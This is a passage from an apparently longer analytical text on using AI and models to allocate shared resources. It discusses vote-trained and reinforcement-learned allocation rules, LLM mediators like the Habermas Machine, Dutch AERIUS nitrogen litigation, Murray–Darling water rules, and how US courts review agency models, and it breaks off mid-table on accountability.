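In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule, because a player could contribute nothing and still collect a quarter of the fund. They rose under the libertarian rule, which leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the richer player didn't, which makes sense if contributing 5 coins returns only 2.5.

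To find a better rule, the team first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games. They then used reinforcement learning to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. Simulated players tended to vote for the rule that had paid them more relative to their starting coins, because relative payout had best predicted real votes in pilot games.

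New groups then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order balanced across groups. Afterwards, they voted for the rule they wanted in a final paid stage. Each rule's chance of being used in that stage equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
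| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% (513 of 776) |
| Libertarian | 60.8% (450 of 740) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% (951 of 1,744) |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% (421 of 736) |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% (244 players) |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, with a penalty for free riders. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when starting inequality was greatest. It won 47.4 per cent of the votes in that case, which was not reliably different from a tie.

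The last two rivals help to explain its success. The rule trained on self-interested players paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. It still lost, because the richer player stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded the poorer players too little for contributing a large share of what they had.

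The method relieves AI researchers of choosing an objective for each new problem, as Koster and colleagues suggest, but only in part. They still chose the game and the majority vote, and they trained the software to win votes from simulated voters who cared only about their own payout. That assumption is reasonable for a game about money but would be less so for a river, where a city voter may want water left for salmon even if she never fishes.

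### Is a majority vote democracy?

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022), object to the name "Democratic AI". In their view, the study is experimental economics combined with machine learning, and finding the most popular policy is only a small part of democracy. They describe three accounts of what else democracy needs. For Joseph Schumpeter, voters choose leaders, who then have to govern. For Robert Dahl, organised groups such as unions and associations press their members' interests. For Jürgen Habermas and other deliberative democrats, people exchange reasons and may change their minds. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences arguably can't allow for this. They similarly consider WeBuildAI's way of involving people hollow unless it is connected to something like deliberation.

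The objection holds for the vote. Koster's players could not talk to each other, form a group, propose a rule of their own or complain about the starting coins. Farmers in a real district can do the equivalent of all these. If an agency replaced its hearings with such a vote, the farmers would lose most of their ways to influence the outcome.

It is less fair as a description of what the team proposed. Koster and colleagues say they don't support government by AI and see their method as a way to design policies that elected representatives would still have to adopt. They acknowledge that a majority could use the method against a minority. In their game, the disadvantaged players were always in the majority, but on a river a small tribe or a few households with shallow wells could lose every vote.

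The critics overlook that the players voted after ten rounds under each rule, so they knew more about the options than most people who answer a survey. An agency can't run a real river under two rules to see which one people like, but it could let farmers play through a simulated drought before asking them. The vote would then be one input to a democratic decision, which seems compatible with everything the critics want.

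### An AI manager for a common pool

The 2022 game supplied new coins every round whatever the players had done before, whereas a fish stock depends on past catches. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) presents a game closer to this problem. A pool holds at most 200 units. In each round, a manager allocates units to four players, who decide how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, and the game ends if the pool is empty. To keep the pool steady, the players together have to return about 71 per cent of what they receive, since 0.71 × 1.4 is roughly 1.

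The comparison rules came from one formula:

share = w × equal share + (1 − w) × share in proportion to what the player returned last round

When w is 1, every player gets the same amount. When w is 0, the allocation depends entirely on what each player last returned, so a player who returns nothing gets nothing from then on. The mixed rule sets w at 0.5.

The researchers again trained neural networks to imitate people, then used reinforcement learning to train a manager on them, this time to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes. In the first experiment, 640 people in 160 groups of four played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each rule. Equal sharing encouraged free riding, and only 5 per cent of its games lasted to the end, compared with 30 per cent under the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule, 60 per cent lasted, but in none of those were all four players still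 receiving anything. Under the learned manager, 65 per cent lasted, and in 55 per cent of those all four players were still active.

The learned manager's groups also earned about 150 per cent more than groups under the proportional rule, the highest-earning of the three, and shared the money more equally. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 under the proportional rule.

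The manager gave generous and fairly equal shares when the pool was full, and was stricter when it was low. When a player returned nothing, it usually cut that player off for one to five rounds, then made a larger offer to draw the player back in. This penalty was mild because the players risked only a small bonus, but a farmer who went without water for the equivalent of five rounds might lose an orchard.

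The learned policy was hard to explain, so the team wrote a simple rule that imitated its main features. It used the same formula but let w depend on the pool:

w = (pool ÷ 200)^22

At 200 units, everybody gets an equal share. At 190, w is about 0.32, and at 150 it is close to zero, so the rule is almost proportional unless the pool is nearly full. In a second experiment, groups earned as much under this rule as under the learned manager, and the money was shared more equally. In a third, with 80 groups per rule, groups earned more under a retrained manager than under the simple rule, but the money was again shared less equally. In a fourth, groups played three games in a row, and their earnings rose from the first game to the last under the retrained manager but fell under the proportional rule.

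The most interesting result for an agency is that players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the learned manager, and preferred to play under it again. The instructions may partly explain this, because players read a full explanation of the simple rule but were told only the learned manager's goal. Still, total earnings evidently didn't capture everything the players wanted. The researchers had chosen that objective, and didn't ask the players about it until after they had played.

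Koster and colleagues' result suggests that an agency could use learning software to find a promising policy, then write a short rule that captures most of the benefit and ask people whether they accept it. The result doesn't establish that an AI manager would save a fishery. Koster and colleagues point out that they tested only people in the UK and the US, and that their players decided how much of an allocation to return, whereas real users often take directly from a shared resource. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review similar work on auctions and taxes in *Deep mechanism design*.

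### Language models as mediators

Games and comparisons reduce people's views to numbers, but language models can work with the reasons people give. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) sorts experiments with these models into four uses: summarising submissions, looking for statements that many people would support, standing in for absent people by predicting their views, and running the discussion.

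The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which a team mainly from Google DeepMind published in 2024. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of statements, say 32, that might express common ground. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the top statement or the top few. Members then write criticisms, and the system uses the same process to produce revised statements. The procedure takes about 15 minutes.

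The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that slightly more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the system, report that groups were less divided after the exercise than before. The first statements weighted minority and majority views in proportion to their numbers, but those produced after the round of criticism gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

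A statement can have everyone's support and still be too vague to use as an objective function. A group of farmers, anglers and city residents might all agree that the river should stay healthy, that farms need reliable water and that the district should reduce waste. That agreement would be real progress in a bitter dispute, but like the Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act, it would not specify how much weight a programmer should give each goal. A mediator that rewards broad agreement may even favour vague wording, because people can more easily reject a specific number. The district would learn more by asking the group about specific allocations, such as whether the river should get 20 or 30 units in a dry year.

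Some philosophers and political theorists object to the search for agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus. It also summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that the target, the training data and the voting rule each contain a view of what discussion is for. In a water dispute, a clear explanation of why two groups disagree might be more useful to a legislature than a statement both can accept.

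Lazar and Manuali argue more broadly that where people have unequal resources and disagree deeply, nobody should use language models to automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or to replace fair and transparent ways of settling conflicts. Suppose a district with senior water rights and a village of farmworkers discuss a drought plan through an AI mediator. If they fail to agree, the district keeps its water, so it can reject any statement that would require it to give up much of that water. The mediator may treat both sides' words equally and still produce a text that favors the stronger side.

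Summaries have similar problems. Most of the comments on the Colorado River draft were form letters. A model that counted every letter would give the campaign organisers more than nine tenths of the total, while one that merged identical letters would count thousands of people as only a few. Somebody has to decide which method is fairer, and a summary can read well without showing that this choice was made.

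The argument is limited because ordinary consultation also favours the powerful, as the meetings on California's RESOLVE model did. A farmworker might find 15 minutes on a phone easier than a day at a hearing. Lazar and Manuali themselves think language models could help people inform themselves, organise and hold leaders to account. A household could use one to find out what a long impact statement means for its well. That would give the household more power without letting a model make any decisions.

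*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit on mediated discussion, since people still have to read, write and come back, and it explores AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This approach can involve many more people, but they hear none of the arguments. A study described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* found people less willing to join a discussion that AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A panel recruited for such a discussion would contain too few sceptics, which is a serious bias if it is asked how much to leave to software.

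### People who can't be asked, and rights that aren't preferences

All these methods require choosing who participates, and that choice can affect the result more than the voting rule does. In WeBuildAI the recipients were organisations, so the people who ate the food were represented only through them, if at all. Allocating a river's water affects irrigators, city residents, farmworkers and anyone whose well depends on the same groundwater. Giving each irrigated acre a vote will let the largest farms dominate the objective, while giving each resident a vote will let the city dominate it.

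People not yet born can't take part, so everybody alive in a basin could vote to empty an aquifer and leave nothing in it for their grandchildren. Some governments appoint a person to speak for later generations. Wales, for example, has a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies and make recommendations but can't overturn their decisions. Such a representative has to guess what people in 2100 will value, but can easily predict that they will need drinking water. This favours protecting a minimum reserve in the aquifer over trying to estimate how future voters would weigh crops against recreation.

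Other species have interests but no opinions about policy. A 2017 New Zealand law made the Whanganui River a legal person, with one guardian nominated by the government and another by the Māori tribes connected to the river. Guardians can argue against a harmful diversion, and biologists can estimate how much cool water a fish needs to survive, but neither can find out how many tonnes of grain the fish is worth, so people have to make that judgement and take responsibility for it.

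Indigenous rights raise a different problem, because the people who hold them can answer a survey but their rights shouldn't depend on its results. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that the creation of a reservation had also reserved water for it. Suppose an agency surveys 1,000 people in a basin and 30 of them belong to a tribe with such a right. If the agency averages the answers, the tribe has 3 per cent of the influence over water that it already has a legal claim to. The agency should instead treat the right as a constraint on the system and negotiate any change with the tribe's own government. The tribe should settle any disagreements among its members about how to use the water.

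### Strategic answers and second thoughts

If an agency asks irrigators to rate their need from 1 to 10 and gives more water to those with higher ratings, many will soon exaggerate their need. Tessler and colleagues give such exaggeration as a reason to combine people's rankings of plans instead of how strongly they prefer each plan, since nobody can rank a plan higher than first.

Rankings make exaggeration harder but don't prevent it. In the earlier Borda count example, plan B beat plan A by 7 points to 6. If the three people who ranked A first pretend to prefer C to B, A keeps its 6 points, B falls to 4 and C rises to 5, so A wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that any voting rule that can choose among three or more options sometimes rewards a dishonest ranking, unless one person always decides. This result is closely related to Arrow's theorem. An agency can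 limit the problem by asking people about general rules before they know who will be short of water.

People who answer honestly may still change their minds. A resident may say that keeping water in the river should always come first, then change her answer when she learns that in a dry year this would leave a village without water. Her second answer is better informed, but it depends on which consequences the agency chose to show her. If the agency had shown her a photograph of dead salmon instead, she might have become more certain of her first answer.

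The agency can partly address this by showing people how each answer would affect every group, in a normal year and in a severe drought, and then asking again. It should publish both sets of answers. If a panel's views change a lot, they no longer describe what the rest of the public thinks, and officials would have to explain why they followed the panel.

### Advice or decision

Even a careful consultation may change nothing, because the agency can ignore the responses and do what it had planned. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale of six "Democracy Levels" that measures how much decision-making power an authority has handed over. They wrote it for AI companies and regulators, but it fits a water agency well.

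| Level | What the public process does | How it might work in a drought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agency chooses the weights |
| 1 | Informs | A citizens' panel advises, and the agency uses the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The panel's rule takes effect unless the agency changes or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The agency has to use the panel's rule if it is legal and feasible |
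| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel meets whenever the reservoir falls to a set level |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how such panels meet |

Most of the examples so far are at or near the lowest level. The public comments and the website on the Colorado River informed the government, which puts them at level 1. WeBuildAI's participants produced a rule precise enough for level 2, but the rule only generated recommendations for staff, who made the final decisions. The Habermas Machine's statements were not binding on anyone. The votes in the 2022 game were binding, but only for four rounds and with a small bonus at stake. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) imagines contributors' models voting as in WeBuildAI, but acknowledges that its researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally.

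A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority can bind itself to a bad decision if the process is unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate. They also give Meta's Oversight Board as an example of a body that has power but wasn't designed to represent the public. They place its binding decisions about individual posts at level 4, while its broader policy opinions are only advisory. A farming lobby that filled a water panel with its supporters would do more damage at level 3 than at level 1.

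They think the moral case for handing over a decision is strongest when it imposes burdens on other people who can't reasonably avoid them, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. Household wells in an overpumped basin fit this description because a family can't choose a different aquifer. But the law may bar an agency from giving up a decision that a legislature assigned to it, so level 3 could require a new statute. There is also a dispute over whether the decision's legitimacy comes from people's consent or only from its results.

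Level 2 is a realistic place to start. Before the next drought, a district could set legal rights, household supply and the river's minimum flow as fixed constraints. It could then ask a paid panel, drawn by lot, how to share the remaining irrigation water. The panel would see several complete allocations and how each would affect every group, and could ask the modellers for others. The district would enter the panel's choice into the software unless it rejected that choice on grounds published before the panel met.

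## Opening the model to the public and the courts

However a district chooses its rules, some people will think their share is wrong. Suppose a drier forecast reduces the district's water from 100 units to 85, and the software cuts the farms from 50 units to 35. A farmer who wants to contest the cut first has to find out what produced it. She needs the code, the data and the assumptions, or at least someone who can examine them for her. She also needs reasons in plain language, because she can't work out from a thousand equations which one to dispute, and she needs an answer while there is still time to save the crop.

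Each of these is of little use without the others. Open code doesn't help a farmer who can't afford a hydrologist, and the hydrologist can't do much without the data. Both also need time, which the people commenting on the Colorado River draft did not always have.

### Publishing a model and explaining a decision

An agency publishes a model by releasing its code, data and assumptions so that outsiders can rerun it. To explain a decision, it must tell the person affected why she got her share and what would have changed it. For example, it could tell a farmer that the river's 20 units and the city's 30 had priority, so the farms absorbed the whole shortfall. It could add that if the district had valued farm water above city water, the farms would have received 65 units and the city none.

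An explanation like this helps her find mistakes about her own farm, such as the wrong acreage. It won't reveal a mistake that affects everybody, such as a forecast that is always too low, because the explanation is based on the same forecast. Somebody has to test the published model to find that kind of mistake. But the published model alone might not help her understand why she lost her water.

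Optimisers make an individual farm's share harder to explain, for two reasons. Because users compete for the same water, each farm's share depends on the data for every other farm, and those farmers may not want the agency to release their data. There may also be no reason for a particular result. Suppose two farms get equal value from water and there is enough for only one. Every way of dividing it gets the same score, so the solver may give it all to the farm listed first in the file. An agency should look for such ties and settle them by a rule it can defend, such as equal shares or a lottery.

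### A peatland group against AERIUS

In the Netherlands, a group of conservation volunteers contested a model-based allocation in court. Dutch farms, traffic and industry release nitrogen compounds that settle on heaths and bogs, where they favour grasses and birches over plants that need poor soil. By the government's count, 118 of the country's 162 Natura 2000 sites, which EU law protects, were receiving too much nitrogen.

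In 2015 the Dutch government began a six-year nitrogen programme, known as the PAS. Ministers expected deposition, the nitrogen that settles on the land, to fall. They made part of the expected fall available to farms, roads and housing as "deposition room". In the Groote Peel, a bog in the south, the deposition room was 87 mol per hectare per year. A mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams.

A simulation program called AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen each project would add to each site. A project that added no more than 0.05 mol needed neither a permit nor a notification. Between 0.05 and 1 mol, a notification was usually enough. Above 1 mol, the applicant needed a permit and a share of the room. In the first 18 months, the authorities received 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

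The group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, looks after the Peel bogs. It challenged permits for six livestock farms in the country's highest general administrative court, a division of the Raad van State (Council of State). The group complained that outsiders could hardly find out what assumptions and calculations lay behind the programme and AERIUS.

In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (Raad van State, 17 May 2017), the court largely agreed. It accepted that AERIUS made partly automated and efficient decisions possible, but reasoned that people who face a "black box" can't check how the authority reached a decision that affects them, and go to court at a disadvantage. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish their choices, data and assumptions fully, in time and without waiting for a request, so that outsiders could assess them, or have an expert do so, and dispute them with reasons. Judges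 also needed this material to review the permits. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had discussed that day's rulings at length but ignored this part.

The court then applied the duty to the programme. The province that had issued the permits said that calculations supported the exemption for projects below 0.05 mol. It claimed that such projects would together add less than 4 mol at 95 per cent of the sites and no more than 7 mol at the rest. But nobody had published the calculations. Officials had explained them orally at a meeting in July 2016, but they had not invited the group, and the slides did not include the calculations. The court said that without them, neither it nor the group could judge the claim.

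Some of the other gaps were in the forecast itself. Ministers expected average deposition to fall from 1,830 mol in 2012 to 1,535 in 2020, mostly because of existing policies. But the concentration of ammonia in the air, which comes mainly from livestock, had not fallen since 2000, even though calculated emissions had. The programme documents did not show how the forecast accounted for this. The province said that assuming economic growth of 2.5 per cent a year provided a safety buffer. The court noted that the programme did not include the growth rate the government actually expected, so nobody could tell how large the buffer was.

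The court rejected one of the group's arguments against the reductions expected from cleaner barns. The group had cited inspections in which 59 per cent of farms had broken the rules for air scrubbers, devices that remove ammonia from the air leaving a barn. The court didn't accept this as a reason to reject the reductions, because newer rules made it possible to check scrubbers electronically. So the judges were weighing the evidence as well as checking for missing documents. But they found the reductions poorly supported on other grounds. For example, the authorities had not shown that their safety margin was large enough if farmers replaced old barns more slowly than expected, or that deposition could not rise locally.

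The judges also had help from an independent foundation that advises Dutch administrative courts on environmental matters. It wrote a report on the case, and its experts answered questions at the hearing. This partly solves the problem of cost, because a volunteer group doesn't have to pay for all the technical knowledge the judges need.

Inspecting the code would not have exposed most of these gaps. A review by RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, found that AERIUS processed emissions and modelled deposition correctly, but it found no justification for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than in other policy work. RIVM developed the main deposition model inside AERIUS, so it was not an entirely independent reviewer, though its criticism of the inputs seems credible for the same reason.

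### Why disclosure did not save the programme

The 2017 judgment gave ministers a chance to repair the gaps but did not settle whether the programme was lawful. The court referred that question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EU's Habitats Directive lets an authority approve a project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave a protected site unharmed. The Dutch programme allocated deposition room before all the measures meant to create it had taken effect.

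The EU court ruled in November 2018 that authorities could rely on such measures only if their benefits were certain at the time of the assessment. The Dutch court gave its final judgment, Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019), on 29 May 2019, almost three and a half years after the province issued the six permits. Bastiaans and Tingen's *Toelaatbaarheid stikstofrelevante activiteiten na PAS-uitspraak Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak* (2019) reports that the court held that the programme conflicted with the Habitats Directive, so authorities could no longer base permits on it. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beantwoording Statenvragen 3517 D66-GL-PvdD* (2019) adds that the exemptions for notified projects, manure spreading and grazing lapsed.

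Publishing every calculation would not have stopped ministers from handing out room that didn't yet exist. But it would probably have exposed the problem sooner, before thousands of people had relied on the programme's promises.

Those people suffered much of the harm. Ministerie van Landbouw, Natuur en Voedselkwaliteit's *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019), the agriculture minister's letter to parliament, described immediate and serious consequences for individual businesses and for plans on housing, infrastructure, flood protection and climate. Farmers who had followed the government's rules by notifying the authorities of a small project suddenly lost their legal cover for it, and they are still waiting for a solution seven years later.

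### How little nitrogen counts

The Dutch are now arguing about the limit below which AERIUS treats a project's nitrogen deposition as zero. The program rounds its results to a hundredth of a mol, so the limit is 0.005 mol per hectare per year, or about 0.07 grams of nitrogen. A project above the limit may need a permit. The government wants to raise the limit so that many small projects won't need one.

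When the agriculture ministry asked the Council of State for advice in 2025, its legal department, Directie Wetgeving en Juridische Zaken, acknowledged that the current low limit has no scientific basis. The limit arose after the 2019 judgment, when officials removed everything connected with the old programme from AERIUS. The minister, Femke Wiersma, wanted a limit of 1 mol, based on an expert opinion that her ministry had commissioned from Arthur Petersen, a professor at University College London. According to the government announcement *Rekenkundige ondergrens voor juridische toets naar Raad van State* (Rijksoverheid, 2025), instruments can't measure deposition below 1 mol, and nobody can link it to one source with enough certainty.

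The Council's advisory division disagreed in May 2025, arguing that nitrogen nobody can measure may still be there and that a model can still estimate it reasonably well (Raad van State, 2025). It distinguished a calculation limit from a threshold. A calculation limit follows from science and marks the point below which nobody can establish that a source caused the deposition. A threshold is a policy choice to exempt small projects, and since the EU ruling it is lawful only if the government has first assessed their combined effect. The Council thought that a 1 mol limit would be legally vulnerable and that the government should first carry out a convincing programme to restore nature.

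The distinction matters because small additions add up. If 100 farms each added 0.9 mol to the same hectare, each would fall below the new limit, but together they would add 90 mol, more than all the room the old programme had provided in the Groote Peel. An official commission defended the low limit for this reason in 2020, although it accepted that the calculations were far less precise than 0.005 mol.

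Adding up contributions can also make an estimate more reliable. If AERIUS overestimates some farms' contributions and underestimates others' at random, the errors largely cancel out over 100 farms, so the total may be fairly accurate even when no single figure is. This only partly answers Petersen, because the errors don't cancel if the model consistently overestimates or underestimates. But it does suggest that a contribution can be too uncertain to blame on one farm without being safe to ignore.

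Supporters of a higher limit also have some good arguments. *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (Backes and Petersen, 2026) says there have long been serious doubts about whether AERIUS is suitable for calculating such small contributions at a particular spot. AERIUS already ignores nitrogen that settles more than 25 kilometres from its source. The parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (2026) points out that the court accepted a comparable restriction in 2023. *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025), by EIB, a research institute for the construction industry, also accuses the Council of inconsistent reasoning.

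But they don't agree on the number. In his motion, Boomsma claimed broad scientific agreement on 0.5 mol. Two weeks later Van der Plas (2026), in *Motie van het lid Van der Plas*, cited scientists in favour of at least 1 mol. If science alone determined the limit, a twofold difference would be surprising. The choice seems to depend partly on whether it is worse to stop a harmless housing project or to let a bog deteriorate, which is the kind of judgement Rudner described.

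The old limit still applies. In June 2026, Directoraat-Generaal Landelijk Gebied en Stikstof (2026), the ministry's nitrogen department, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the latest date for a higher one. On 3 November, the cabinet brought that date forward to 1 July 2027. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026) makes the new date conditional on Parliament first adopting new nitrogen targets and the measures to meet them, and on binding rules to stop deposition from rising in particular regions. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the new limit.

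These conditions respond to the Council's main objections by putting measures first and addressing the problem of many small projects. The minister, Jaimi van Essen, expects them to guard against the legal risks. ANP's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that legal experts still fear a court will strike the limit down. If that happens, a second group of people could lose their legal protection after relying on a number in the software.

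### Rules outside the model in the Murray–Darling Basin

Dutch authorities at least had to use one program with published versions. In Australia's Murray–Darling Basin, irrigators hold licences for a share of the available water, and state agencies announce how much each licence will receive. Celine Steinfeld and colleagues at UNSW Sydney studied how that amount is determined on two rivers in New South Wales. Open Forum reports Steinfeld's view that ordinary people have almost no chance of working out how a licence comes to receive its water.

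Managers on the Gwydir allocate water only after it has reached the dam, while those on the Macquarie also allocate water that they expect to arrive, based on past flows. Suppose a dam holds 60 units and past flows suggest that another 40 will arrive. Under the Gwydir rule, managers would allocate 60 units now and more later, as water arrives. Under the Macquarie rule, they would allocate all 100 now, and if only 10 more units arrived, they would be 30 units short.

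Steinfeld's team calculated what would happen if each river were managed under the other's rules. The long-term volume available to irrigators and the environment changed by between −6 and +0.1 per cent on the Gwydir, and by between −4 and +22 per cent on the Macquarie. These differences came from the management rules, not from different models of the rivers. An expert who checked only the simulation of rainfall and flow could therefore find no errors in it and still miss a choice of rules that can change the available volume by as much as 22 per cent.

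One agency runs both rivers under the same state law, and the ecologist Richard Kingsford, who worked on the study, sees no clear justification for the difference. Some of the rules are in legislation, but others are poorly documented and leave managers room to interpret them. Publishing code can't reveal rules that exist mainly in the managers' habits.

Kingsford also blames the Macquarie's allocation rule for the river's severe shortages in the recent drought. During the long drought of the 2000s, the state suspended the water plans on the Macquarie and two other rivers, which allocated water that was expected but not yet stored. Plans that allocated only stored water stayed in force on the Gwydir and two other rivers. This pattern supports his view, but six rivers are a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. Allocating water early also helps farmers, who learn sooner how much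 they can plant.

### How much water may people take?

South Australia lies at the downstream end of the basin. In 2018 its government set up a royal commission, led by the barrister Bret Walker, to examine how the federal Murray–Darling Basin Authority had set the basin-wide limit on water extraction. Under the Water Act 2007, that limit must reflect an "environmentally sustainable level of take", the amount of water people can remove without compromising important ecosystems.

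In 2010 the authority estimated that the environment needed between 3,000 and 7,600 more gigalitres (billion litres) of water a year. After angry protests in farming towns, the 2012 Basin Plan provided for reducing water use by 2,750 gigalitres a year. The authority said the plan balanced environmental, social and economic outcomes, a balance the Act lists among its aims.

Walker reported in January 2019 that the authority had misread the Act. In his view, the Act required it to set the sustainable level on environmental grounds alone and allowed it to consider economic effects only when choosing how to reach that level. He also found that the authority had acted unlawfully by disregarding climate change projections, and he criticised it for disclosing too little for outside scientists to check its figure. He concluded that the authority had presented a political compromise as a scientific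 result.

The authority denied acting unlawfully or improperly and said it had used the best available science. Walker never heard its current staff in person, because the federal government went to the High Court to stop him from compelling them to testify. His interpretation of the Act isn't binding, since a royal commission can only report and recommend, but it is a serious legal argument. The Act defines the sustainable level by what ecosystems can withstand, regardless of the cost to farms.

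Later reforms dealt mostly with other problems. In 2021 a separate Inspector-General took over enforcing the plan from the authority that wrote it. A 2023 law gave governments more time to recover water and made it easier for the federal government to buy water from irrigators. The authority's review of the plan, due in 2026, is the main opportunity to reconsider the limit and take a drier climate into account. The authority is again doing the calculation itself, so outsiders will need the modelling early enough to test it.

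### How American courts review a model

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. Its decision is arbitrary and capricious if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

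A model fails this test only if it is a very poor fit. In 1994 a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic air pollution model for one industrial chemical, because the model had no rational relationship to how that chemical behaves. Otherwise judges usually defer on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed nuclear regulators to assume that permanently stored waste would release no radiation. The regulators had openly discussed the uncertainty, and the Court said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

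*San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Authority v. Jewell* (2014) applied this deference to water. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had called for limits on pumping from California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta to protect the delta smelt, a small fish. It had compared past conditions from one model with projected conditions from another. A trial judge found this arbitrary, since some of the apparent change could come from differences between the models. The appeals court reversed and deferred to the agency's choice, though it found the agency's report badly written. The trial judge had identified a real scientific weakness, but such a weakness does not by itself make a decision arbitrary.

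American law has a disclosure duty similar to the Dutch one. Since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), federal appeals courts have generally required agencies to disclose the critical data and methods behind a rule in time for public comment. Judges normally review only the record that the agency had when it decided, so a city that wants a court to consider a rival model should submit it during the comment period, which may last only 45 days.

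Two recent Supreme Court decisions changed this kind of review in opposite directions. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) began when herring fishers objected to paying for the observers a federal agency placed on their boats. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they must still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". Judges then check only that the agency stays within the limits of that power and reasons properly.

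*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) strengthened deference in a different area, environmental review. Regulators had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court wanted them to analyze more of the extra drilling and refining that the line would cause. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that courts should give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental impact statements, and that a flaw in a statement doesn't automatically invalidate the decision. This will make it harder for Nevada to argue that the Colorado River statement neglected economic harm.

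These decisions give judges more control over which objectives an agency may legally choose and less over the analysis of their effects. For example, a judge can decide without deferring to the agency whether the statute permits it to use crop revenue as its objective, but will probably accept an analysis that simulates the effects under too few possible futures.

### Can a judge test a value judgement?

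Suppose a federal agency ran the district with the city, the farms and the river. A US court would treat the complaints about its allocation very differently.

| Complaint | What the court would probably do |
|---|---|
| The software has the wrong acreage for a farm | Require the agency to correct it |
| The statute doesn't allow crop revenue as the objective | Decide independently what the statute means |
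| The agency ignored household wells | Send the decision back, if the statute makes the wells relevant |
| The forecast is too wet | Accept the forecast unless it is clearly unreasonable |
| The river should get 30 units instead of 20 | Nothing, if the statute allows both and the agency gave reasons |

The last complaint is purely about values, and the court would examine only the procedure and the reasons. It could still require the agency to admit that it chose 20 and explain why. This is somewhat useful because legislators can't object to a choice they never learn about. But an agency that loses on these grounds can write a better explanation and choose 20 again.

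The Dutch court went further in 2019 because the law it applied already contained a value judgement. The Habitats Directive requires near certainty that a project will do no harm, which implies that damaging a protected site is much worse than refusing a harmless project. Walker similarly read the Australian Water Act as parliament's decision to put the environment first. The Multiple-Use Sustained-Yield Act gives a judge far less guidance on how much weight to give nature, since it lists five purposes without ranking them.

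A court can therefore test a value judgement in a model against one that legislators have already made, though legislators can change theirs. In January 2025, a Dutch court ordered the state to bring nitrogen deposition below the critical level on half of the country's nitrogen-sensitive nature by the end of 2030, because a statute set that target. The bill that the cabinet sent to parliament in November 2026 would replace such targets with limits on emissions from farming, industry and transport. If it passes, Dutch judges will no longer be able to apply the target behind that order, but they will still be able to apply the Habitats Directive, which the Dutch parliament can't amend.

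## Who answers for the system, and who can change it

A court reviews an allocation only after the fact, and only if somebody sues. The farmer who lost water because of a dry forecast would be better off if a particular person had to justify the forecast while there was still time to correct it. But at least six parties help determine her share, and each can avoid answering for it.

| Party | What it decides | Its likely excuse |
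|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The purposes of the allocation | It left the details to experts |
| Agency | The objective, weights and constraints | The statute required them |
| Modellers | How to simulate the river, and with which data | The agency approved the model |
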